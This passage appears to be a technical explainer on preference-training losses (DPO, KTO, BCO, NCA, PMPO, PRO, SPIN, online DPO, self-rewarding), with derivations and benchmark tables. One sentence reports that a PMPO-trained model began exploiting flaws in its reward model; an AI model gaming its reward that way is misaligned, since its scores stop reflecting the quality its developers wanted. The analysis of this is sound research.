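The result is useful to anyone who runs DPO after SFT, but it is weak evidence for the theory. A smaller learning rate could help for other reasons, such as reducing overfitting, and the models in the middle column were another team's published checkpoints. The gain also wasn't universal. When Wang and colleagues replaced DPO with SimPO, a variant without a reference model, Mistral's win rate on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

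Another, more direct test used losses from two other divergences that keep some restraint on the policy. The Pearson loss maximises $z-z^2/4$, where $z$ is the log-ratio plus a term for expected reward. This peaks at $z=2$, so raising $z$ further no longer improves the objective. After DPO, the Pearson version scored 20.1% on Llama-3 against 19.4% for ordinary SFT at the smaller learning rate, and 23.1% against 21.5% on Mistral. Win rates near 20% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these gains may be noise.

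Another of their experiments shows how far apart the two targets can be. They split the data into four parts and alternated between SFT on UltraChat, a set of demonstration dialogues, and DPO on UltraFeedback. The third DPO stage brought the length-controlled win rate to 13.3%, and the next SFT stage cut it to 5.1%. The two earlier switches from DPO to SFT had also cut it to just under 5%, about the same as after the first SFT stage. The different data as well as the different losses could explain these drops, but one would expect them if SFT pulls the policy back to its demonstrations however good the policy has become.

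## How do methods for unpaired feedback work, and what is left of them without rejected responses?

Methods for unpaired feedback show that preference training can work without pairs, which is different from showing that it can work without rejected responses. Suppose a chat product collects a thumbs-up on a response to one user's question and a thumbs-down on a response to another's. The data contain no pairs, but half of the responses are bad, and a method such as KTO lowers their likelihood. Removing the bad responses from each method's loss shows how much that method relied on them.

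### KTO: a reference point instead of a partner

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, take their loss from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In that theory people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and their sensitivity shrinks with distance from it. KTO measures each response's log-ratio against a reference point $z_0$. With $u=\beta(\rho_\theta(x,y)-z_0)$, the loss is

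$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,(1-\sigma(u)) & \text{if the response is good}\\ \lambda_U\,(1-\sigma(-u)) & \text{if the response is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight good and bad responses, respectively. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Estimating it from the policy's own responses would be slow, because the policy would have to generate them during training. KTO instead estimates it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. No gradient flows through $z_0$.

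The gradient is the response's score times a weight of $\lambda\beta\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, with a minus sign for good responses and a plus sign for bad ones. The product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is 0.25 at $u=0$, 0.10 at $u=\pm2$ and 0.007 at $u=\pm5$. A good response therefore has little influence once the model has learned it, or if its likelihood has fallen far below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues see the low weight on such unlikely responses as protection against mislabelled examples, but acknowledge that it can also make the model miss good responses that are hard to learn.

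The KTO paper's experiments support the claim that KTO does not need pairs. Zephyr-β-SFT, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, scored 40.0 on GSM8K after one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback and 53.5 after one epoch of KTO. With only one response per prompt, either the chosen or the rejected one, KTO still scored 50.0. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, KTO with one response per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, against 60.0% for DPO. That difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data.

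However, Ethayarajh and colleagues made their good and bad labels by splitting UltraFeedback's pairs, so each label depended partly on the other response in the pair. Training on one response per prompt shows that the loss works without the other response, but not that an annotator could have labelled the first equally well without seeing the other.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports that a Llama-7B model still beat DPO when up to 90% of the good responses were discarded and all the bad ones were kept. This is nearly the opposite of chosen-only training. To compensate, the weight on each good response, $\lambda_D$, was raised to 13.33, while the weight on each bad response, $\lambda_U$, stayed at 1. The paper's general advice is to give the good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten good responses per bad one and $\lambda_D=1$,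 $\lambda_U$ should be between 6.7 and 10, so that a few bad responses keep a large influence. If there are no bad responses, no value of $\lambda_U$ can restore the balance.

Without rejected responses, KTO's loss reduces to $\lambda_D(1-\sigma(u))$, whose gradient is SFT's with a different weight on each example. The reference point can change that weight, but it can't push down any response's probability, because no gradient flows through it. If β is small, the weights are nearly equal. At β = 0.01, the factor $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ in the weight is 0.248 for a response with a log-ratio 20 above $z_0$, compared with 0.25 at the reference point.

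Ethayarajh and colleagues ran this version too, on the good responses only.

| Loss | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.0 | 7.2 | 29.7 |
| KTO, β = 0.01 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 29.6 |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 31.1 |

At β = 0.01, KTO's average is almost the same as SFT's, as expected from the weights. The higher average at β = 0.1 comes entirely from GSM8K, and both versions of KTO did worse than SFT on AlpacaEval 2. These scores aren't comparable with the Zephyr results, where the SFT baseline scored 39.0 on GSM8K.

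KTO needs its changing weight when bad responses are present. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a variant of the full loss that replaces the sigmoid with the identity function, which gives every response a constant weight. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1. This is likely because the variant pushes against bad responses with constant strength, as DPO does without its weight. If the bad responses were removed, this variant would be plain SFT.

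KTO also optimizes for a different policy than DPO does. In the example with two styles of answer, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 45%. If $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$, the good and bad labels together push B up and A down, so the policy moves towards always answering in style B, whatever β is. If only the good labels remain, KTO pushes both styles up, and 72% of the remaining examples are in style A. At β = 0.1, the policy then answers in style B about 28% of the time, the same as under SFT.

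### Classifiers with an absolute threshold

An unpaired loss needs a reference level for judging whether a response's likelihood is high or low, because it has no partner response to compare with. KTO estimates this level from the batch. Another approach treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier, positive for good responses and negative for bad ones.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) (BCO) shows that training such a classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss. Let $a$ be the implicit reward of a good response, $b$ that of a bad one, and δ a shift that moves the threshold away from zero. The standard classification loss is

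$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=-\log\sigma(a-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-b)$$

For two responses to the same prompt, this is always larger than DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(a-b)$. Writing out the sigmoids makes the reason clear:

$$\big(1+e^{\delta-a}\big)\big(1+e^{b-\delta}\big)=1+e^{b-a}+e^{\delta-a}+e^{b-\delta}>1+e^{b-a}$$

Driving the classifier's loss down therefore drives DPO's down too. The gap between the two losses is smallest when δ is halfway between $a$ and $b$. For the earlier pair, with log-ratios of −10 and −40 and β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −1 and −4. DPO's loss is 0.05, while the classifier's is 1.33 with no shift and 0.40 with δ = −2.5. Without the shift, the classifier misclassifies the chosen response because its reward is below zero, even though it is well above the rejected response's reward.

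BCO also requires the good and bad responses to come from the same distribution of prompts. If most of the thumbs-down came from coding questions and most of the thumbs-up from requests for recipes, the classifier could separate them by topic. Training would then make good and bad answers alike less likely for coding questions. Paired data avoid this problem because every prompt has one chosen and one rejected response.

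The weight on a good response's score is $\beta\sigma(\delta-a)$, where δ is the threshold. Without bad responses, only the first term of the loss remains, which is a shifted one-sided logistic loss. A developer could then set δ to the average reward of the good responses. The threshold would rise along with those rewards, so the typical weight would stay near β/2 and the loss would behave much like SFT.

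Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) fixes the absolute level in another way. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, give its loss for a pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(a)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-a)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-b)$$

The chosen response appears in two terms, one that raises its likelihood and one that lowers it. Its net weight is $\beta\big(\sigma(-a)-\tfrac12\sigma(a)\big)$, which is zero at $a=\log2$ and negative above that. At β = 0.1, the weight reaches zero when the response is 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model. The rejected response has a weight of $\tfrac12\beta\sigma(b)$, which shrinks as that response becomes less likely.

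Without the last term, the loss uses only chosen responses. It raises a chosen response's likelihood to a fixed level and lowers it if it is above that level. The gradient is still a multiple of $s_w$, but unlike in SFT, the multiplier can change sign. The table gives the weight on a good response, divided by β, with no shift for BCO and with $z_0=0$ and $\lambda_D=1$ for KTO.

| Implicit reward | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
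|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCO (one-sided logistic) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| KTO | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| NCA | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.43 |

These differences can disappear in practice. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best NCA result for Llama 3.1 8B with β = 0.0003. At that value, the weight on a chosen response reaches zero only when its log-ratio reaches 2,310. A response with a reference log-likelihood of −400 can't reach that target, because its log-ratio can't exceed 400. As its likelihood rises from the reference value, its weight stays between 0.20 and 0.25 times β. Without the rejected responses, NCA at this setting would therefore be hard to distinguish from SFT.

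### PMPO: good responses, bad responses and a KL term

The full objective of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, called PMPO, has one term for good responses, one for bad responses and one that keeps the policy near the reference model. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

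where α divides the weight between good and bad responses and κ sets the strength of the KL term. With α = 1 and κ = 0, the bad responses drop out and the objective is exactly SFT on the good ones, which the expectation-maximisation argument already justified.

The term for bad responses comes from the same argument. Every response either succeeds or fails, so the log-likelihood of the successes is that of all the reference model's samples minus that of the failures. The average log-likelihood of all samples equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, so the KL term works like SFT on everything the reference model writes, good and bad.

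In most of the experiments, half the samples were labelled good. The average over all samples is then half the average over good ones plus half the average over bad ones. Substituting this into the objective gives the net weight on each kind of response, assuming the samples come from the reference model.

| Setting | α | κ | Net weight on good | Net weight on bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
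| Bad only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues use these settings by default. Their method for learning from bad responses alone has, on average, the same objective as SFT on the good responses, because its KL term covers everything the reference model writes, including the good responses. Only the setting that uses both good and bad responses makes the bad ones less likely.

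The net weights also explain why training on bad responses needs a strong KL term. With α = 0, the net weight is κ/2 on good responses and κ/2 − 1 on bad ones. At κ = 0, training only pushes the model away from bad responses, and performance in simulated control tasks collapsed quickly. Those tasks needed κ above 1, where the upward push on good responses exceeds the downward push on bad ones. Training on good responses alone worked about equally well for every κ from 0 to 2.

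For the language experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on 500,000 prompts from real chats. The model wrote four responses per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top two counted as good. Training on the good responses alone raised the reward, but more slowly than training on both good and bad responses. PMPO trained on both was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst of the four.

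The version with both signals learned faster, but it was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, it began to do worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4, although it still beat the original Gemma. The good-only version in this experiment also depended on responses it didn't train on, because the reward model had to compare all four to pick the best two.

Bad examples play a much larger role in a robotics experiment on stacking objects using camera images. The data were 140,000 recorded attempts from an earlier reinforcement learning run. A value function, which predicts future reward, labelled the steps in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad. Behavioural cloning, the robotics counterpart of SFT, imitated all 140,000 attempts regardless of quality.

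| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 24 |
| Good steps and cloning | 26 |
| Good steps only | 27 |
| Bad steps and cloning | 77 |
| Good steps, bad steps and cloning | 93 |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn that they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and that it might be weaker in more natural settings. The labelled part contained few good steps, so a model trained on those alone had little to learn from. Cloning used plenty of data but also trained the model to imitate the failures. Subtracting the bad steps cancelled much of that imitation.

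The table doesn't include a comparison with deleting the bad steps from the cloning data and imitating the rest. That would use the labels only as a filter, without a loss that lowers the probability of bad steps. The jump from 24 to 77 shows that knowing which steps are bad is valuable when the training data are full of them, but it doesn't show whether the model has to train on those steps to benefit.

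### PRO: splitting DPO's loss into two parts

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, arrive at an unpaired method by rewriting DPO's own loss. The rewriting is easiest to follow for one pair with margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma(m)=-\frac m2+\log\cosh\frac m2+\log2$$

The first part, $-m/2$, is a sum of separate terms for the two responses. It raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, each with a constant weight of β/2. The second part is a regulariser that grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction, and it contains no information about which response won. At a margin of 3, the first part pushes the margin up with a factor of 0.5 and the regulariser pushes it back with a factor of 0.453. This leaves 0.047, which is DPO's usual sigmoid factor.

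Averaged over all pairs drawn from a sampling distribution μ, the loss becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\log\cosh\frac{m_{12}}2\Big]$$

plus a constant, where $m_{12}$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$. Guo and colleagues write the regulariser as a KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability $\sigma(m_{12})$, which is the same quantity.

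The score $s(y)$ is the response's win rate minus one half. In the two-style example it is +0.20 for B and −0.05 for A. The scores average to zero over the sampler's responses. The score reduces comparisons to one number per response, and a thumbs-up or a numerical rating can replace that number.

The same formula shows why DPO doesn't determine absolute likelihoods. In an ordinary dataset, the regulariser covers only the labelled pairs and depends only on their margins. Guo and colleagues point out that the regulariser doesn't need labels, so it could also cover pairs with unlabelled responses.

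Suppose an unlabelled response has a log-ratio of zero and β = 0.1. A labelled pair with log-ratios of −10 and −40 has rewards of −1 and −4. Comparing each labelled response with the unlabelled one adds penalties of 0.12 and 1.33. A pair with log-ratios of +15 and −15 has the same margin, but its penalties are 0.26 each. The wider regulariser therefore favours the second pair, where the chosen response has become more likely.

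Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regulariser, if an optimum exists, the ratio of policy probability to reference probability there is the same for every unlabelled response. Responses with positive scores have higher ratios, and those with negative scores have lower ones. With one chosen and one rejected response, the chosen one has the highest ratio, so it must be more likely than under the reference model because probabilities sum to one. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, so in a real model, shared parameters could still make the chosen response less likely.

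The full regulariser covers too many responses to compute. PRO, the practical method, treats all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response" whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. This needs no extra sampling. When the labelled responses are long, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both models, so its log-ratio is almost zero. The regulariser then keeps each labelled response near an absolute level, much as BCO and NCA do.

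PRO labels each good response +½ and each bad one −½, then subtracts the average label. With one good response per hundred bad ones, the average is −0.49, so the good response scores 0.99 and each bad one −0.0099. The two groups therefore have equal total weight without tuning $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. Guo and colleagues report that PRO performed about as well at this ratio as with balanced data, and that it matched or beat DPO and several methods designed for particular kinds of feedback. As in the KTO test, the good responses were the scarce ones.

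Without bad responses, every label in PRO is +½, so subtracting the average label makes every score zero. Only the regulariser remains, and its optimum is the reference model, so PRO learns nothing from the good responses. A developer could leave out the subtraction, which would restore an upward push on every good response. If the regulariser then has the same relative strength as in DPO and the hyper response is at zero, the formula for a single pair again gives the one-sided logistic loss.

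### Do pairs still help when they are available?

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses on the same preference pairs. They call a loss pairwise if it depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, as DPO does, and pointwise if it pushes each response towards its own target. All eight losses use rejected responses, so the comparison tests the effect of pairing in the loss. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families.

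Two of the losses differ only in whether they compare the chosen and rejected responses directly. ORPO's penalty, used here without the SFT term, compares the odds of the two responses. The other loss, from Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), has one term that raises the odds of the chosen response and another that lowers the odds of the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to both losses. They tuned every method over a range of β values and, in nearly every case, several learning rates. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

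| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Maths, Qwen2.5 7B | Maths, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | | 2.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
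| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

At 14B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard and the maths benchmarks, but at 7B the two groups overlapped. They were also close for Llama 3.2 3B, both in general instruction-following and in summarising Reddit posts. The pointwise APO-Zero had the best summarisation result, a 92.6% win rate.

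For Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014. This is the smallest the test can give, because there are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and 1/70 is about 0.014. But the losses also differ in other ways, so comparisons that change only the pairing are more convincing. At 14B, ORPO scored 2.0 points higher than ASFT in maths. In two further tests that put the same score function into a pairwise and a pointwise loss, the pairwise version scored 2.4 and 0.9 points higher.

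Their explanation is that all responses to some prompts score high, while all responses to others score low. This doesn't affect a pairwise loss, because a shift common to both responses cancels. A pointwise loss pushes every chosen response up and every rejected one down, so it also trains the model to remove differences between prompts, which uses up some of its capacity. Very small models lack the capacity to do this on hard tasks, and on easy tasks models have enough to spare, which would explain why the gap appears only between these extremes.

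Gorbatovski and colleagues produced this pattern in a simulation. They trained tiny networks to score pairs of artificial responses, and in one condition they added 0.9 to both scores for half the prompts. All the losses reached the same accuracy without this added bias, but the pairwise losses did better with it at intermediate network sizes. The difference disappeared in larger networks. The simulation supports the explanation, but they designed it around the mechanism they wanted to test.

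These results seem to conflict with KTO's success against DPO. KTO isn't among the eight losses, but APO-Zero is the same as KTO on paired data with $z_0=0$ and $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider $z_0=0$ acceptable when the model has already had SFT on the good responses. Tuning could explain much of the conflict, since they used β = 0.1 for DPO, while in the later comparison DPO did best on UltraFeedback at values between 0.003 and 0.01. A better-tuned DPO might have closed the gap. The reference point $z_0$ may also help KTO, since removing it lowered KTO's GSM8K score from 53.5 to 49.5.

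The comparison's data also favours pairwise losses, because UltraFeedback's labels are relative and a pointwise loss has to treat them as absolute. A pairwise loss can't be used on feedback that was never paired.

One experiment suggests that rejected responses help even when the loss doesn't compare them directly with chosen ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B by SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses alone, then trained that model on the full pairs without tuning β for ORPO or ASFT. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.7% after SFT and rose to 16.4% with ASFT, 23.4% with DPO and 24.1% with ORPO. ASFT uses a pointwise loss. With β at 1, its term for the chosen response is exactly the SFT loss averaged over tokens, so it differs from SFT only by adding a separate term that penalizes the rejected response. The extra epoch of training may account for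 part of the increase over SFT.

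## Can the model's own samples stand in for the rejected responses?

A developer who has only good responses can still train on pairs by having the model write the rejected ones. For example, the hospital with ten thousand written answers could have its model answer the same questions, then label the written answer in each pair as the better one. No annotator compares the two, so the hospital would be assuming that the written answers are better than the model's current ones.

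### SPIN: demonstrations against the previous model

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned this idea into a method called SPIN, which works in rounds. Let $\pi_t$ be the model at the start of round $t$. It writes one response $y'$ to each prompt, and the new policy then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)$$

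This is DPO's loss with the previous model as both the reference model and the source of rejected responses. The trained policy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$ and generates new rejected responses for the next round.

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN stops once the model's distribution equals that of the demonstrations, $\pi_w$. At that point $y_w$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so a pair is equally likely to appear in either order. If a policy gives a pair a margin of $m$, it gives the swapped pair a margin of $-m$. The two losses add up to at least 2 log 2 because the logistic loss is convex. So no policy can get the average loss below log 2, which is its value at the start of the round.

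They also work out where one round leads if it reaches the minimum of its loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is Theorem 4.3 with $\pi_t$ as both the reference and the rejected distribution, so at β = 1 a single round has the same target as SFT.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the process naturally converges to the demonstrations, but their formula supports this only if β is above 0.5. Each full round multiplies the difference in log-odds between the model and the demonstrations by $1-1/\beta$. At β = 0.1 the factor is −9, so the model overshoots and ends up further away on the other side. If the demonstrations use style B 28% of the time and the model 20%, one full round takes the model to 95%, as before, and the next takes it to almost zero.

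In practice, each round lasted two epochs at a low learning rate, which presumably kept the model well short of these minima. The first three rounds used β = 0.1. The last used β = 5.0, where the factor is 0.8 and overshooting is impossible.

The starting model was Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat200k, and SPIN reused 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The table shows scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

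| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| SPIN, first round | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, fourth round | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |

SPIN improved the model's score by about five points using demonstrations it had already been trained on, while more SFT on them made it slightly worse. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three-quarters of the gain. SPIN trained for much longer than the extra epoch of SFT, but length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since a separate SFT run gained less than one point from its second and third epochs.

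An example from the SPIN paper shows what a rejected sample can add. Asked how people commute in Southampton, the SFT model invented exact percentages for cars, bikes and walking. The demonstration said that it had no current data and answered in general terms, and after one round of SPIN the model answered as the demonstration had. SFT raises the likelihood of the cautious answer, but its loss doesn't include the invented percentages.

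### Why fresh samples cancel out

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* analyses a closely related setting and reaches the opposite conclusion about the rejected responses. The chosen responses are again fixed, but the rejected ones come from the current policy at every step. DPO then approximately reduces to SFT on the chosen responses plus a small KL penalty (Theorem 4.5).

The proof depends on the fact that a model's own samples have an average score of zero:

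$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Pushing down every response in proportion to how often the model writes it has no net effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the first components of the scores are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1. Their average, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.09 − 0.06 − 0.03 = 0, and the other two components also average to zero.

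DPO's average gradient is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-m)(s_w-s_l)]$. When the margin is small, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac m4$, which splits the gradient into two parts:

$$-\frac\beta2\,\mathbb{E}[s_w-s_l]+\frac\beta4\,\mathbb{E}\big[m\,(s_w-s_l)\big]$$

In the first part, $s_l$ averages to zero. What remains is $-\tfrac\beta2\mathbb{E}[s_w]$, the SFT gradient times β/2.

The second part is smaller, because the margin $m=\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)$ brings in another factor of β. Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Multiplying out gives four products:

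- $\rho_w s_l$ averages to zero, because for a given prompt the two responses are independent and $s_l$ averages to zero.
- $\rho_l s_l$ averages to the gradient of $K=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which follows from differentiating $K$ and using the zero-average identity once more.
- $\rho_l s_w$ averages to $K$ times the average of $s_w$, because the average log-ratio of the policy's own samples is $K$.
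- $\rho_w s_w$ doesn't simplify.

Collecting the terms gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx-\frac\beta2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1-\frac\beta2(\rho_w-K)\Big)s_w\Big]+\frac{\beta^2}4\nabla_\theta K$$

Theorem 4.5 keeps the KL term but neglects the correction inside the brackets, although both are of order β². The correction gives less weight to chosen responses whose log-ratio is already above $K$, much as the one-sided logistic loss does. The KL term and the correction both become small relative to the SFT gradient as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty's coefficient is 0.05 times that of the SFT loss.

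### Where the approximation breaks

The first weak point is the straight-line approximation of the sigmoid. At a margin of 1 it gives 0.25, close to the true value of 0.27, but at a margin of 2 it gives zero instead of 0.12, and at larger margins it has the wrong sign. A small β doesn't guarantee small margins, because at β = 0.1 a log-ratio difference of only 20 gives a margin of 2. In a 200-token response, that is an average of 0.1 per token.

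Rejected responses sampled from an older model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ have a larger effect than samples from the current model. Their average score is $-\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ instead of zero. Because DPO subtracts this score, each step also pushes the policy away from the older model.

SPIN can differ from SFT because the policy changes during a round while the rejected responses stay fixed. At the start of a round, the policy is still $\pi_t$, the model that wrote the rejected responses, and every margin is zero, so the average gradient is exactly the SFT gradient times β/2. As the policy changes, the rejected responses no longer represent its current outputs, and the push away from $\pi_t$ grows.

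The size of the effect is easiest to see in where training would end. With fresh samples, the rejected distribution in Theorem 4.3 is the policy itself, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_w(y\mid x)^{\frac1{1+\beta}}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac\beta{1+\beta}}$$

With the same shares of B and β = 0.1, this policy gives B 27% of the time, compared with 28% for SFT and 95% for DPO when the rejected samples come from the original model. This calculation doesn't assume small margins, so if the policy can represent any distribution, drawing the rejected samples from the current policy is enough to bring DPO's target close to SFT's.

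The identity also describes an average over many samples from the full distribution. It doesn't hold for low-temperature sampling, which favours likely tokens, or for selecting the worst of several samples. Even with correct sampling, a single rejected response can have a large score, so a batch of 32 pairs adds noise that SFT doesn't have.

### Online DPO against continued SFT

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests the theorem on Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open checkpoint based on Llama 3.1. For each prompt, a reward model picked the best of five available responses as the chosen one. One method continued SFT on the chosen responses, and the other used DPO with β = 0.1 and rejected responses sampled from the model being trained. The data came from UltraFeedback (about 42,000 prompts) and Open Assistant 2 (about 4,600). The table gives averages over three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled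 win rates, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Data | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Continued SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
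| UltraFeedback | Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

The scores are very close. Online DPO is ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, which may reflect a small real advantage, but the largest gap (1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2) is only about one standard error.

This result is useful to a developer choosing between the two methods, because SFT got nearly the same scores without generating any responses during training. It is weaker as evidence for the theorem, because different kinds of training can produce similar scores. DPO runs that used the same UltraFeedback chosen responses, but fixed rejected responses from other sources, scored between 33.6 and 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2, and the theorem doesn't cover those runs. Good chosen responses may be enough to bring most reasonable methods to about this level.

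SFT's learning rate was also twice as high as DPO's. A constant factor such as β/2 matters little under AdamW, so if the gradients matched, one learning rate should have worked for both. The paper doesn't report how often the rejected samples were refreshed, and the theorem depends on that.

A more direct test would compare the gradients of the two losses on the same batches, or measure the KL divergence between the two trained models. It could also track the likelihood each model assigns to held-out rejected responses, which may differ considerably even when the models' benchmark scores are equal.

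### When the model writes both responses

If the rejected responses come from the current model, they get better as it improves, so the quality gap between them and the chosen responses shrinks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that this does little harm, because the model learns mainly from the chosen responses. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a shrinking gap can stall training.

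In self-rewarding, a model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO using the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. In one study, which ran four rounds of this with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' GPT-4o-mini quality scores shrank by a factor of about nine. The model's internal representations of the two also grew more alike.

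They prove that the length of $s_w-s_l$ is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, so the gradient should shrink as the responses converge. The constant can differ from pair to pair, so the bound forces the gradient to zero only if the constant doesn't grow as the responses converge.

The two papers' claims are compatible because their chosen responses come from different sources. With fixed demonstrations, the average SFT gradient reaches zero only when the model has nothing left to learn from them. In self-rewarding training, the model generates the chosen responses itself. If its scores barely separate good responses from bad, the chosen ones are close to random samples from the policy. The average SFT gradient on them is then also close to zero, so dropping the rejected responses wouldn't restore the training signal.

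The proposed remedy keeps the chosen and rejected responses distinct by drawing them from different sets of models. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of the samples from the current model and the initial SFT model. The chosen response can come from a temporary model that has had an extra stage of DPO. The table shows each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 across its rounds, with GPT-4o as the judge.

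| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | | | 8.7% |
| Repeated SFT | Model's best samples | None | 9.6% |
| SPIN | Dataset answers | Model's samples | 8.9% |
| Self-rewarding | Model's best samples | Model's worst samples | 19.9% |
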